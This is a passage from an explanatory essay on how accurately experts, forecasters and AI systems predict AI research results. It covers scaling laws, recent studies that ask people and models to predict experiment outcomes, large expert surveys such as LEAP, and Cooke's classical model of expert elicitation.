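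The inventors in all these cases were experts with working code and measurements, which is far more than Goertzel or Lenat had when they made their forecasts. Many were still wrong about whether their gains would carry over. Part of the reason is selection. If a hundred teams each try a useless change and five get good results by chance, those five are the most likely to publish.

### Scaling laws as an alternative to intuition

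One way to reduce the guesswork is to train a series of small models, measure how the error falls and extend the curve. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or computing power. For language models, the error is usually the *loss*, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to more than 400 models:

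*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The two fractions shrink as the model and its data grow. The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

The largest models used to fit the formula had about 16 billion parameters. The table extends the formula to two much larger models, DeepMind's existing Gopher and a new model called Chinchilla, both of which took about the same amount of computing to train.

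| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (*N*) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (*D*) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss due to limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss due to limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted total loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

The formula predicts that Chinchilla will perform better than Gopher, although Chinchilla is a quarter of the size. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on almost every task, including a broad exam on which it scored 67.5% to Gopher's 60%. Researchers at Epoch AI later found that the formula's published constants did not fit the data well, but their corrected formula makes the same prediction.

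This result overturned expert advice that was itself based on a scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that "big models may be more important than big data". For a tenfold increase in computing power, they recommended making the model 5.5 times as large but using only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. For two years companies had built models that were too large for the data they used. Fitting a scaling law still requires judgment about which experiments to run. Kaplan's group had measured carefully, but its training setup made extra data look less useful than it was.

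OpenAI gave the best-known demonstration of the method with GPT-4. Shortly after training began, its researchers predicted the model's final loss from smaller models that had used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power. They fitted the curve *L* = *aC*ᵇ + *c*, where *C* is computing power, and used no partial results from GPT-4. OpenAI published the prediction and the result together in March 2023, and the prediction was highly accurate. None of the historical forecasts about symbolic AI was nearly as precise over such a large jump in scale.

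But the curve describes one design trained in one way, and researchers can't use it for a new architecture until they have trained a series of small versions. Even then, a comparison at one size can mislead, because an advantage may shrink as models grow, as it did for the new optimizers. A funder would learn more by asking for results at four or five sizes and checking whether the advantage holds.

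Loss is also a poor guide to particular abilities. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, while the full model got 80%. No one could have predicted from a smooth loss curve at what model size this jump would come. The jump may be partly because an answer is correct only if every digit is right. If a model's accuracy on each digit of a three-digit answer rises from 46% to 93%, its accuracy on whole answers rises from 10% to 80%. OpenAI managed to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, but its researchers said some other abilities remained hard to predict.

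The link between loss and ability can also change with the architecture. Zhao and colleagues tried one form of attention that raised the loss by only 2.4%, yet average accuracy on their tests fell from 48% to 32%. A loss forecast also contains almost no information about safety. A model can lower its loss by getting better at predicting both helpful advice and instructions for a crime, and the formula does not predict which of them the model will produce when asked.

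## Experiments that ask researchers to predict results before the test is run

The historical cases are a small and uneven sample, and few of the people who made famous claims gave a probability. Since 2025 several research groups have tested foresight more directly. They describe an experiment whose result is hidden or doesn't exist yet, ask people or AI systems to predict it, and count the correct predictions. Most of the experiments involve modest changes to existing methods, so these tests measure something narrower than judgment about a new architecture. But the researchers can check every prediction against a result, and nobody can leave the wrong ones out of the record.

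### Choosing between two published ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025; not the Wen who compared optimizers) took the questions in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* from conference papers. Each question describes a research goal and two ideas from the same paper, and asks which did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. For example, a question might compare two ways of tricking a language model into breaking its rules, where the better one succeeds more often.

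The human forecasters were 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, who had published an average of about 19 papers each. Five worked on each of five topics, such as reasoning or efficient models, and they spent about nine minutes on each question. Across 45 pairs of ideas, the majority vote of the five experts was right 22 times (48.9%), slightly worse than chance. An AI system that Wen and colleagues trained for the task was right 29 times (64.4%).

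With only 45 questions, both scores are imprecise. The 95% interval, a range of true accuracies that fit the score reasonably well, runs from 35% to 63% for the experts and from 50% to 77% for the system. The experts may have had no skill or a little, but probably not much more. If each expert had independently been right 60% of the time, a majority of five would have been right 68% of the time, which is above the experts' interval.

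The system's lead over the experts is also uncertain. Both answered the same questions, so the comparison depends on the questions that only one of them got right. A lead of seven questions would pass the usual test of statistical significance only if there were nine or fewer of these. If the experts' errors were unrelated to the system's, we would expect about 23 such questions.

Wen and colleagues also took the best of the five experts on each topic, and these five people together scored 60.0%. This is no evidence that a funder could have found a good forecaster in advance, because Wen and colleagues picked them by their scores on the same questions, and there were on average nine questions per topic. If five people answered nine questions by tossing coins, the best of them would on average get about 69% right.

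The experts agreed with the majority on their topic 75.1% of the time, which sounds like a consensus. But five coin-tossers would also often agree with their own majority. They would all agree once in 16 questions, split four to one in 5 of 16 and split three to two in 10 of 16. The average share in the majority is therefore

(1 × 100% + 5 × 80% + 10 × 60%) / 16 = 68.75%

The experts' figure is only slightly higher. It is consistent with the experts weakly sharing an opinion, with each having about a 70% chance of favouring the same idea, and that opinion being right about half the time. Wen and colleagues found that when the more mathematically complex of two ideas was the worse one, the experts often chose it anyway, which is probably one source of their shared errors.

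The answers used to score the experts are also not fully reliable. They come from tables in papers whose authors usually wanted one of the ideas to do best, and re-tests of changes to the Transformer showed that such gains often don't carry over. An expert who rightly doubted a published gain would have been marked wrong.

The AI system combined a literature search with a version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs. On the full test of 1,585 pairs it scored 77%, compared with about 52% before that training. Wen and colleagues asked it every question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted it wrong if its answer changed. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule. The experts answered each question only once, which gave them an advantage.

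Later work confirms that a model can learn this task from past results. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and trained a small model with 8 billion parameters. It picked the winner 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for the much larger GPT-5 without special training. Another version of the small model scored 67.5% on questions from Wen and colleagues' test. Mule and colleagues compare this with the untrained GPT-4.1, which scored lower, but the trained GPT-4.1 scored 77%. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model for a related task, which correctly predicted the terminal output of 77.9% of 1,700 machine-learning programs, compared with 41.1% for the best general-purpose model.

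### From promising proposal to finished project

Published papers leave out most ideas that failed, so Wen and colleagues also tested their system on unpublished ideas. It correctly predicted the outcome of 21 of 33 comparisons. The experimental results came from a project that had followed each idea from proposal to finished experiment, whatever the outcome.

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) builds on an earlier study in which expert reviewers scored proposals for new ways of prompting language models. Researchers had written some of the proposals, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the rest. For the new study, Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and gave each one a proposal, chosen at random within a topic the researcher knew. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their proposals and wrote short papers about the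 results. They could change details such as the test data, but not the method. Fifty-eight reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing whether a person or an AI had proposed them.

| Average score out of 10 | 19 human ideas, before | After | 24 AI ideas, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
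| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before anyone had tried them, and lower on every measure afterwards. The final differences could be due to chance, since there were only 43 projects. But the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores did. For effectiveness, the AI ideas fell 1.88 points and the human ideas fell 0.05.

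On average, reviewers were roughly right about how effective the human ideas would be, but they could not tell which ones would work. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for AI ideas, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. For excitement, the correlation was 0.21 for human ideas and −0.32 for AI ideas, so the AI proposals that had excited reviewers most tended to become the less exciting projects.

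These correlations are rough estimates. With 19 human ideas, the true correlation for effectiveness could plausibly be anywhere from −0.44 to 0.47. The scores given after execution are also opinions, and disagreement among reviewers weakens any correlation. So reviewers may have some ability to rank proposals, but Si and colleagues found little sign of it.

The reviewers' comments help explain the gap. Before the experiments were run, many assumed the method would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Once results existed, almost every reviewer considered them. Reviewers also began to notice missing comparisons and high computing costs, which they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that did not exist. Six others had promised human evaluations, which the researchers replaced with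 automatic ones to save time and money. Excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

On the reviewers' scale, an effectiveness score of 5 meant mixed results and 6 meant a noticeable improvement on some tests. Both groups averaged below 5, so the typical idea did not reliably beat existing methods. All the ideas were prompting techniques that one person could test within three months. Reviewers have to assume far more when they judge a proposal for a new architecture.

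### Research taste

*Research taste* is skill at choosing problems and experiments and drawing the right conclusions from results. People often say that leading researchers have it, and it may sound like foresight. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the part that concerns experiments, using eight AI development tasks, such as selecting training data and adapting existing models. A participant describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI system, the same for everybody, writes the code, runs it on a single processor and reports the result. The participant then designs the next experiment, and this repeats until 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours in all are used up.

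Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or NVIDIA. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. If the best expert needed 40 hours of processor time to reach a score and an AI system reached it in 20, the system was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. One of its runs cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for an expert's.

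The tasks gave participants a clear score to improve, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, on four of the tasks, its efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had been able to see their scores. With only four tasks, that fall could be due to chance. The best experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

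Choosing experiments well is a different skill from predicting their results, because someone choosing experiments can learn from each result. Suppose that each design has a one-in-five chance of working. A researcher who can test ten independent designs has an 89% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.8¹⁰), even without being able to predict which. A funder who must choose one of the ten before any are tested has a 20% chance of choosing one that works. A researcher with an excellent record of finding designs that work may therefore have built it through quick, careful testing, and may be no better than the funder at choosing a design before it is tested.

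Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction separately, with AI systems but not with the experts. They asked each system to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main study, given each experiment's plan and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. They measured each error relative to how much the score typically changed from one experiment to the next in that run.

| Forecast | Average error |
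|---|---|
| The score will be the same as last time | 0.61 |
| The score will equal the best so far | 0.56 |
| Recent AI systems | About 0.41 |
| Lowest possible error, estimated by repeating experiments | 0.21 |

Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because repeating an experiment with a different random starting point gives a slightly different score. The AI systems had closed about half of the gap between the simplest rule's error and this minimum. That is useful, but the remaining error is large, even though the systems had just seen results from similar experiments. On current trends, Jaffe and Sherburn expect models to close 90% of the gap by about 2030.

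### How much a partly accurate forecast is worth

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) estimated how much money forecasts can save even when they are far from perfect, in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* They started with working programs for eight old machine-learning competitions, such as recognising dog breeds or toxic comments. AI systems proposed 288 changes to these programs and carried them out, and 269 of the changes had usable results. Five AI systems then had to predict the new score from the old program, its score and the changed code.

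The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall 82% of the time. Its forecasts accounted for about half of the variation in the results (*R*² = 0.49). The *R*² ranged from 0.39 on the dog breeds task to 0.94 on the toxic comments task.

Under a simple model in which forecasts and results both follow a bell curve, the square root of *R*² gives the share of the best idea's gain that a user can expect from picking the idea with the highest forecast. An *R*² of 0.49 means the correlation between forecasts and results is 0.7, so an idea whose forecast is *z* standard deviations above average will on average have a result 0.7*z* standard deviations above average. Among ten ideas, the highest forecast is typically 1.54 standard deviations above average, so that idea's result will be about 0.7 × 1.54 = 1.08 above average. The best actual result is also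 typically 1.54 above average, so the user can expect 1.08/1.54, or 70%, of the largest possible gain. This share is the same for any number of ideas, because the 1.54 changes but still cancels out.

The 70% is probably too high for ordinary research. Bansal and colleagues asked for half the changes to make the program worse, so the results would cover a wide range. When researchers compare proposals that are all meant to help, the differences are smaller and harder to see. If the predictable differences between ideas were half as large and the unpredictable part stayed the same, *R*² would fall to 0.19 and the share of the gain to 44%.

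All five systems underestimated large effects. When the score changed by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted a change of about 1.2. This is not a reason to raise its forecasts, because the largest results are usually due partly to luck, which even an ideal forecaster would not predict. The published figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 1, the actual gain averaged about 0.8 (0.49/0.61), so its most optimistic forecasts were slightly too high.

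The designer of an architecture may know things about it that an outsider cannot. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested a similar case, in which AI agents predicted the results of experiments they had proposed themselves. Six models read recent NLP papers and proposed 415 small experiments. For each one, they set a threshold for success and gave a probability of reaching it. Another AI system then tried to run all of them, including those the agents had ranked last.

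The experiments reached their thresholds 37% of the time. The agents' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast based only on the success rate for other papers (lower is better), so the agents had some foresight. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the written plans, forecast about as well, so knowing more about their own proposals did not measurably help the agents.

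The agents were also weak at setting priorities. In 38% of cases, an agent's first choice among its five proposed experiments was the one a panel of AI auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But choosing the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well. Kanke had no human forecasters or auditors, so a human designer's inside knowledge might still be more useful than an agent's.

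### Knowing which results are predictable

Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, found experts who knew when their predictions were likely to be right. Such forecasters can be useful even if they are usually wrong. The researchers wrote 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, and gave them to specialists in the same subfields, three quarters of whom had doctorates. Some questions were multiple choice, while others required a number or an explanation.

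The specialists got only about 20% right, and AI systems scored between 14% and 26%. Guessing would have scored roughly 10% to 13%, because about 40% of the questions offered three or four options. The specialists also rated how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The most predictable group must have been small, because the overall score would have been above 20% if that group had made up more than a fifth of the questions.

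The AI systems' ratings of their own chances of being right had almost no relation to whether they were right. But the systems did better on questions that the human specialists had rated predictable, so the specialists' ratings reflected something about the questions and not just their own knowledge.

This result is more encouraging than Kahneman's experience of being wrongly certain about officer candidates. One possible reason is that Sehwag and colleagues asked about more than confidence. Judging whether established principles settle a question is different from judging how convincing an answer feels. AI experts may find that distinction harder to make, because AI has fewer established principles than physics or chemistry. Wen and colleagues asked their NLP experts only for a choice and a reason, so their study cannot show whether they do.

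### From small changes to whole architectures

Of these experiments, *ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to asking about architecture, though it used very small networks. Ren, Guo and colleagues showed ten machine-learning researchers a made-up dataset and three training recipes, and asked which recipe would produce the best network. They kept only clear-cut questions, in which the best recipe's worst result in ten runs beat every result from the other two. The researchers averaged 51% and the best of them scored 66%, while guessing would give 33%. Someone who knew about a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest would score about the same as the average researcher.

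On questions where only the architecture differed, the best researcher got 14 out of 22 right. Leading AI systems were weakest on these questions, scoring at most 61% although they reached 76% overall. GPT-6 Astra got only 38% of the architecture questions right. Ren and colleagues found pairs of questions that compared the same three recipes on different datasets, with a different recipe performing best on each. The four AI systems they tested usually chose the same recipe both times, so they were right about half the time. If even a tiny network's advantage can depend on the data, a new architecture's success on a few demonstration problems is weak evidence that it will succeed on others.

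The researchers in this study did show some foresight, but they were comparing familiar parts. Most machine-learning researchers have seen what happens when they make a network wider or change its learning rate. They have much less experience to draw on when judging an unbuilt architecture, so it seems reasonable to expect their predictions to be less accurate than for small changes.

Small changes may be hard to judge because their effects are small. Mule and colleagues' trained model picked the better of two ideas 71% of the time when their results were close and about 85% of the time when the gap was two or three times as wide. All five of Bansal and colleagues' systems also predicted the direction of a change more accurately when the smallest effects were excluded. An expert might therefore be able to tell a sound architecture from a hopeless one, even if the same expert can't tell which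 of two prompting methods is better.

Some history supports the idea that large differences in performance are easier to predict. Critics could foresee the explosive growth of the General Problem Solver's searches and the limits of simple perceptrons, because each design faced one specific obstacle and fell far short of what its task required. But Minsky and Papert wrongly judged multilayer networks to be sterile, even though the eventual difference in performance was just as large, so a large difference is easy to predict only if someone already understands its cause.

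None of these experiments tested whether experts can predict that a whole architecture will work, which is harder because every essential part has to work. Wen and colleagues asked which of two ideas would win, and the winner may still be useless for the larger goal. The participants in TasteVal also didn't have to judge anything radically new. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify all of the human experts' solutions and 540 of those submitted by models. Most adjusted or combined known methods, some changed a known method, and none contained a part that was new to the literature.

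AI systems that learn from past results do not yet solve this problem. They improved by studying thousands of outcomes of the same kind, and they did worse on less familiar material. The score of Mule and colleagues' model fell from 77% to 46% on tasks outside NLP, partly because the new test included comparisons with closer results. Nobody has thousands of finished architectures to train on, and existing cognitive architectures share so few tests that it would often be impossible to say which of two had performed better.

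## What surveys and formal elicitation of AI experts have shown

The people in those experiments mostly judged small changes whose results arrived within months. Surveys have asked AI experts much larger questions, such as when machines will be able to do every kind of human work. Many of the answers will take decades to check, and very few surveys have asked whether a particular architecture will succeed.

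### Ninety-five dates and a spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 257 predictions about AI that researchers at the non-profit Singularity Institute had collected from publications since 1950. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor had given a range.

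Predictions often differed by fifty years, so many must be wrong by decades. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) pointed out that the predictions could still be informative as a group, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

About a third of the predictions Armstrong and Sotala examined (34 of 95) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. One popular explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the work sound important, but too distant for the predictor to be embarrassed during their career. Another is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the second explanation, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

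They also found that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed looked much like the rest, and concluded that recent predictions might suffer from the same errors. This comparison is weaker than it seems because the group of failed predictions could include only fairly short-range ones. A 1970 forecast that AI was a century away, for example, could not have failed by 2012.

The best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, rested on a mistake that Katja Grace of AI Impacts described in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016). The spreadsheet recorded how each person had reached their prediction, but not whether that person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently treated the 62 entries marked "expert authority" as experts and the other 33 as non-experts. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks therefore appeared in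 both groups. Ben Goertzel counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the unreliable *Life* article about Shakey, counted as an expert.

Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made the error, and Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who made them. Armstrong and colleagues had repeated the finding in a 2014 paper, before Grace's correction, so that paper doesn't independently support it.

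| Group | Share predicting AI in 10–25 years | Share predicting AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These groups are small, but they seem to differ. People working directly on AGI were the most optimistic, perhaps because optimists are more likely to choose that work. AI Impacts guessed that sampling such an optimistic group could make the median date about two decades earlier. Supporters of a new architecture are also selected for optimism about it, so their agreement with one another adds little evidence that it will work.

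### Surveys of thousands of researchers

A large survey can reach researchers who would never have published a prediction. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that, if science continued without disruption, unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

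A 2016 survey had given 2061, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether researchers changed the date in response to real progress or were still placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, as they had in the past. The 2047 date is within that range, 24 years after the survey. But if researchers had kept predicting AGI the same number of years ahead, the date would have moved seven years later between 2016 and 2023. It moved 14 years earlier, and almost all of the change came in the year after ChatGPT appeared. The researchers were probably responding to new evidence, though they may have responded too much or too little.

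The answers also depended heavily on wording. Grace and colleagues asked some participants when machines would be able to perform every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The date for a 50% chance was 2116, which is 69 years later than the date for every *task*. The gap makes little sense, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

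The form of the answer also made a difference. Some participants gave the year by which they thought an event would have a 50% chance of happening, while others gave the chance that it would happen within a certain number of years. The second group's answers tended to imply later dates. A survey that asks about an architecture in only one way could therefore report an effect of its wording as expert opinion.

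Some of the shorter-range forecasts can already be checked. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, expected that AI would not be able to write a high-school history essay for years. Language models were writing such essays within months. The forecast from the 2023 survey was at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. AI agents can already do this, but that doesn't make the forecast wrong, because a well-calibrated forecaster expects half of all events to happen before their 50% date.

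### Forecasts with known outcomes

Forecasting contests are easier to score because the organisers set the date and the test in advance. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, asked professional forecasters how well the best AI systems would do on several benchmarks by June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected a score of 12.7%, and the best system scored 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. But they slightly overestimated how well image classifiers would resist pictures altered to fool them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that forecasters also underestimated progress in Steinhardt's next contest, and that AI experts underestimated it even more.

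A larger test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The participants included experts in these subjects and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the forecasts with the outcomes for the 38 questions that now have answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results that later occurred.

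| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The actual score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The actual score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The actual score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat each result as a yes-or-no event, the experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. But there were only four questions, and all four depended on how quickly language models would improve, so the wrong forecasts amount to little more than one large error.

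The experts here did better than the superforecasters, but those in Steinhardt's contests did worse than the forecasters, so knowledge of AI hasn't given a dependable advantage. The experts and superforecasters here made errors in the same direction, but they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. Their median forecasts for 2024 were $3.50 a kilogram from experts and $4.50 from superforecasters, while the actual price was $7.50.

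Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual participants were no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but no more accurate than the trend formula. A funder asking how good existing systems will be next year should therefore start by extending the trend, but a new architecture has no trend to extend yet.

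More recent one-year forecasts have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored survey predictions for 2025 from people interested in rapid AI progress. Their benchmark forecasts were mostly close, though they underestimated the best score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 percentage points. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

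The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and asks its members new questions every month. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff of leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). About half of the variation in their forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

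LEAP also compares experts with laypeople, as Armstrong and Sotala had tried to do. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while the median member of the public expected 50%. But computer scientists made much the same forecasts as economists and policy specialists. Either technical knowledge of AI systems makes little difference to such forecasts, or the other experts had already picked up the technical experts' views.

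Most LEAP questions concern 2027 or later, but reality has already caught up with a few of the forecasts.

- LiveCodeBench Pro tests AI on difficult programming problems. The median forecasts were a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030. An AI system had already reached 33% when the institute published them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.
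- METR, an independent evaluator, measures task length by how long a skilled person would need. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI system could complete software tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% success, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

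These cases exaggerate how much the panel underestimates progress, because a forecast for 2030 can be proved too low in 2026 but can't be proved too high until 2030. The contests with fixed dates don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that forecasters expected too little of language models.

Some LEAP questions are hard to score because of their rules. In late summer 2025, the panel estimated how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' medians as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the problem concerning the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Two months later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis.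 *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day.

Even so, the correct answer for 2027 will be "no". LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution, and the institute must wait at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped design LEAP, gave only 2% for 2027 because of this wait, but 40% for 2030 (Forecasting Research Institute, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). The experts' 10% for 2027 will get an excellent Brier score of 0.01, although AI found the proofs more than a year before the deadline. If the institute accepts one of the proofs by 2030, the experts' 20% for that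 year will score 0.64 and Mayland's 40% will score 0.36.

On the general speed of progress, Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario in 2030. Panellists had divided 100% among three scenarios according to which would be *closest* to reality, so an expert could give the rapid scenario 23% while thinking it very unlikely that everything in its description would come true. After a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's online announcement, objected to its summary of this result, the institute changed the wording.

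### Surveys that ask about an architecture

A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) included a more direct question about an architecture than any of these surveys did. The AAAI surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Seventy-six per cent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed in producing AGI.

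This result can't be scored as a forecast, though it is often cited as evidence that language models are a dead end. The question gave no date and no test of general intelligence. It also didn't define "current AI approaches", so it is unclear whether training by trial and error would count. In addition, researchers may never test scaling on its own.

Nor does the result mean that experts gave scaling a 24% chance. Suppose the 76% who were doubtful thought success 20% likely, and the remaining 24% thought it 70% likely. The average would be

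0.76 × 20% + 0.24 × 70% = 32%

The average could be much lower or higher if "unlikely" is read differently. The survey shows that doubt was widespread but not how strong it was, which a funder would also need to know.

LEAP's experts had to explain their forecasts in writing. Those who gave a low probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem often argued that the current kind of language model could not do such work at all. Several said it would take "entirely new architectures", and some mentioned systems that combine neural networks with symbolic AI. Most of those who gave high probabilities thought gradual improvements to language models would be enough, especially with human help and tools such as Lean, the language in which Alpöge's proof is written.

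The results of 2026 support the second group. They contradicted the claim that mathematics on this level needed an entirely new architecture about 14 months after it was made. Some of the same experts had given AI only a 10% chance of success by 2040. The claim that symbolic AI has a part to play could survive, because a sceptic might count a language model working with a symbolic proof checker as one of the combined systems they had in mind.

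Skilled forecasters have made similar mistakes about architecture. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models still couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and thought they might not be the right tool. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), after the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents were probably level with skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. He now works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the test results don't depend on his opinion.

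A better survey question would separate the goal, the architecture and the date. LEAP already defines AGI fairly precisely, as a commercial system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A survey could ask for the probability that any system will meet this definition by the end of 2035, and the probability that a system of a named design will do so by then. The two answers would distinguish between views that the AAAI question could not separate. An expert who answered 20% and 15% would be confident in the design but doubtful about the date, while one who answered 60% and 15% would expect something else to meet the definition first.

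### Cooke's classical model

A plain survey gives every expert the same weight, however good their judgment. In the *Delphi method*, experts see one another's anonymous answers and revise their own over several rounds. This can produce agreement without making anyone more accurate. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed another form of *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probabilities. His *classical model* gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Risk analysts have used it for subjects such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions.

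The test questions, called *seed questions*, ask for quantities that the organiser knows or will soon learn, but that the experts don't know. For each question, an expert gives three numbers, chosen so that they think the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. These numbers divide the possible values into four bands. If the expert is well calibrated, then over many questions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values will fall in these bands, from lowest to highest.

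The *calibration score* is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To calculate it, the organiser measures the gap between the actual shares *sᵢ* and the ideal shares *pᵢ*:

*G* = Σᵢ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*)

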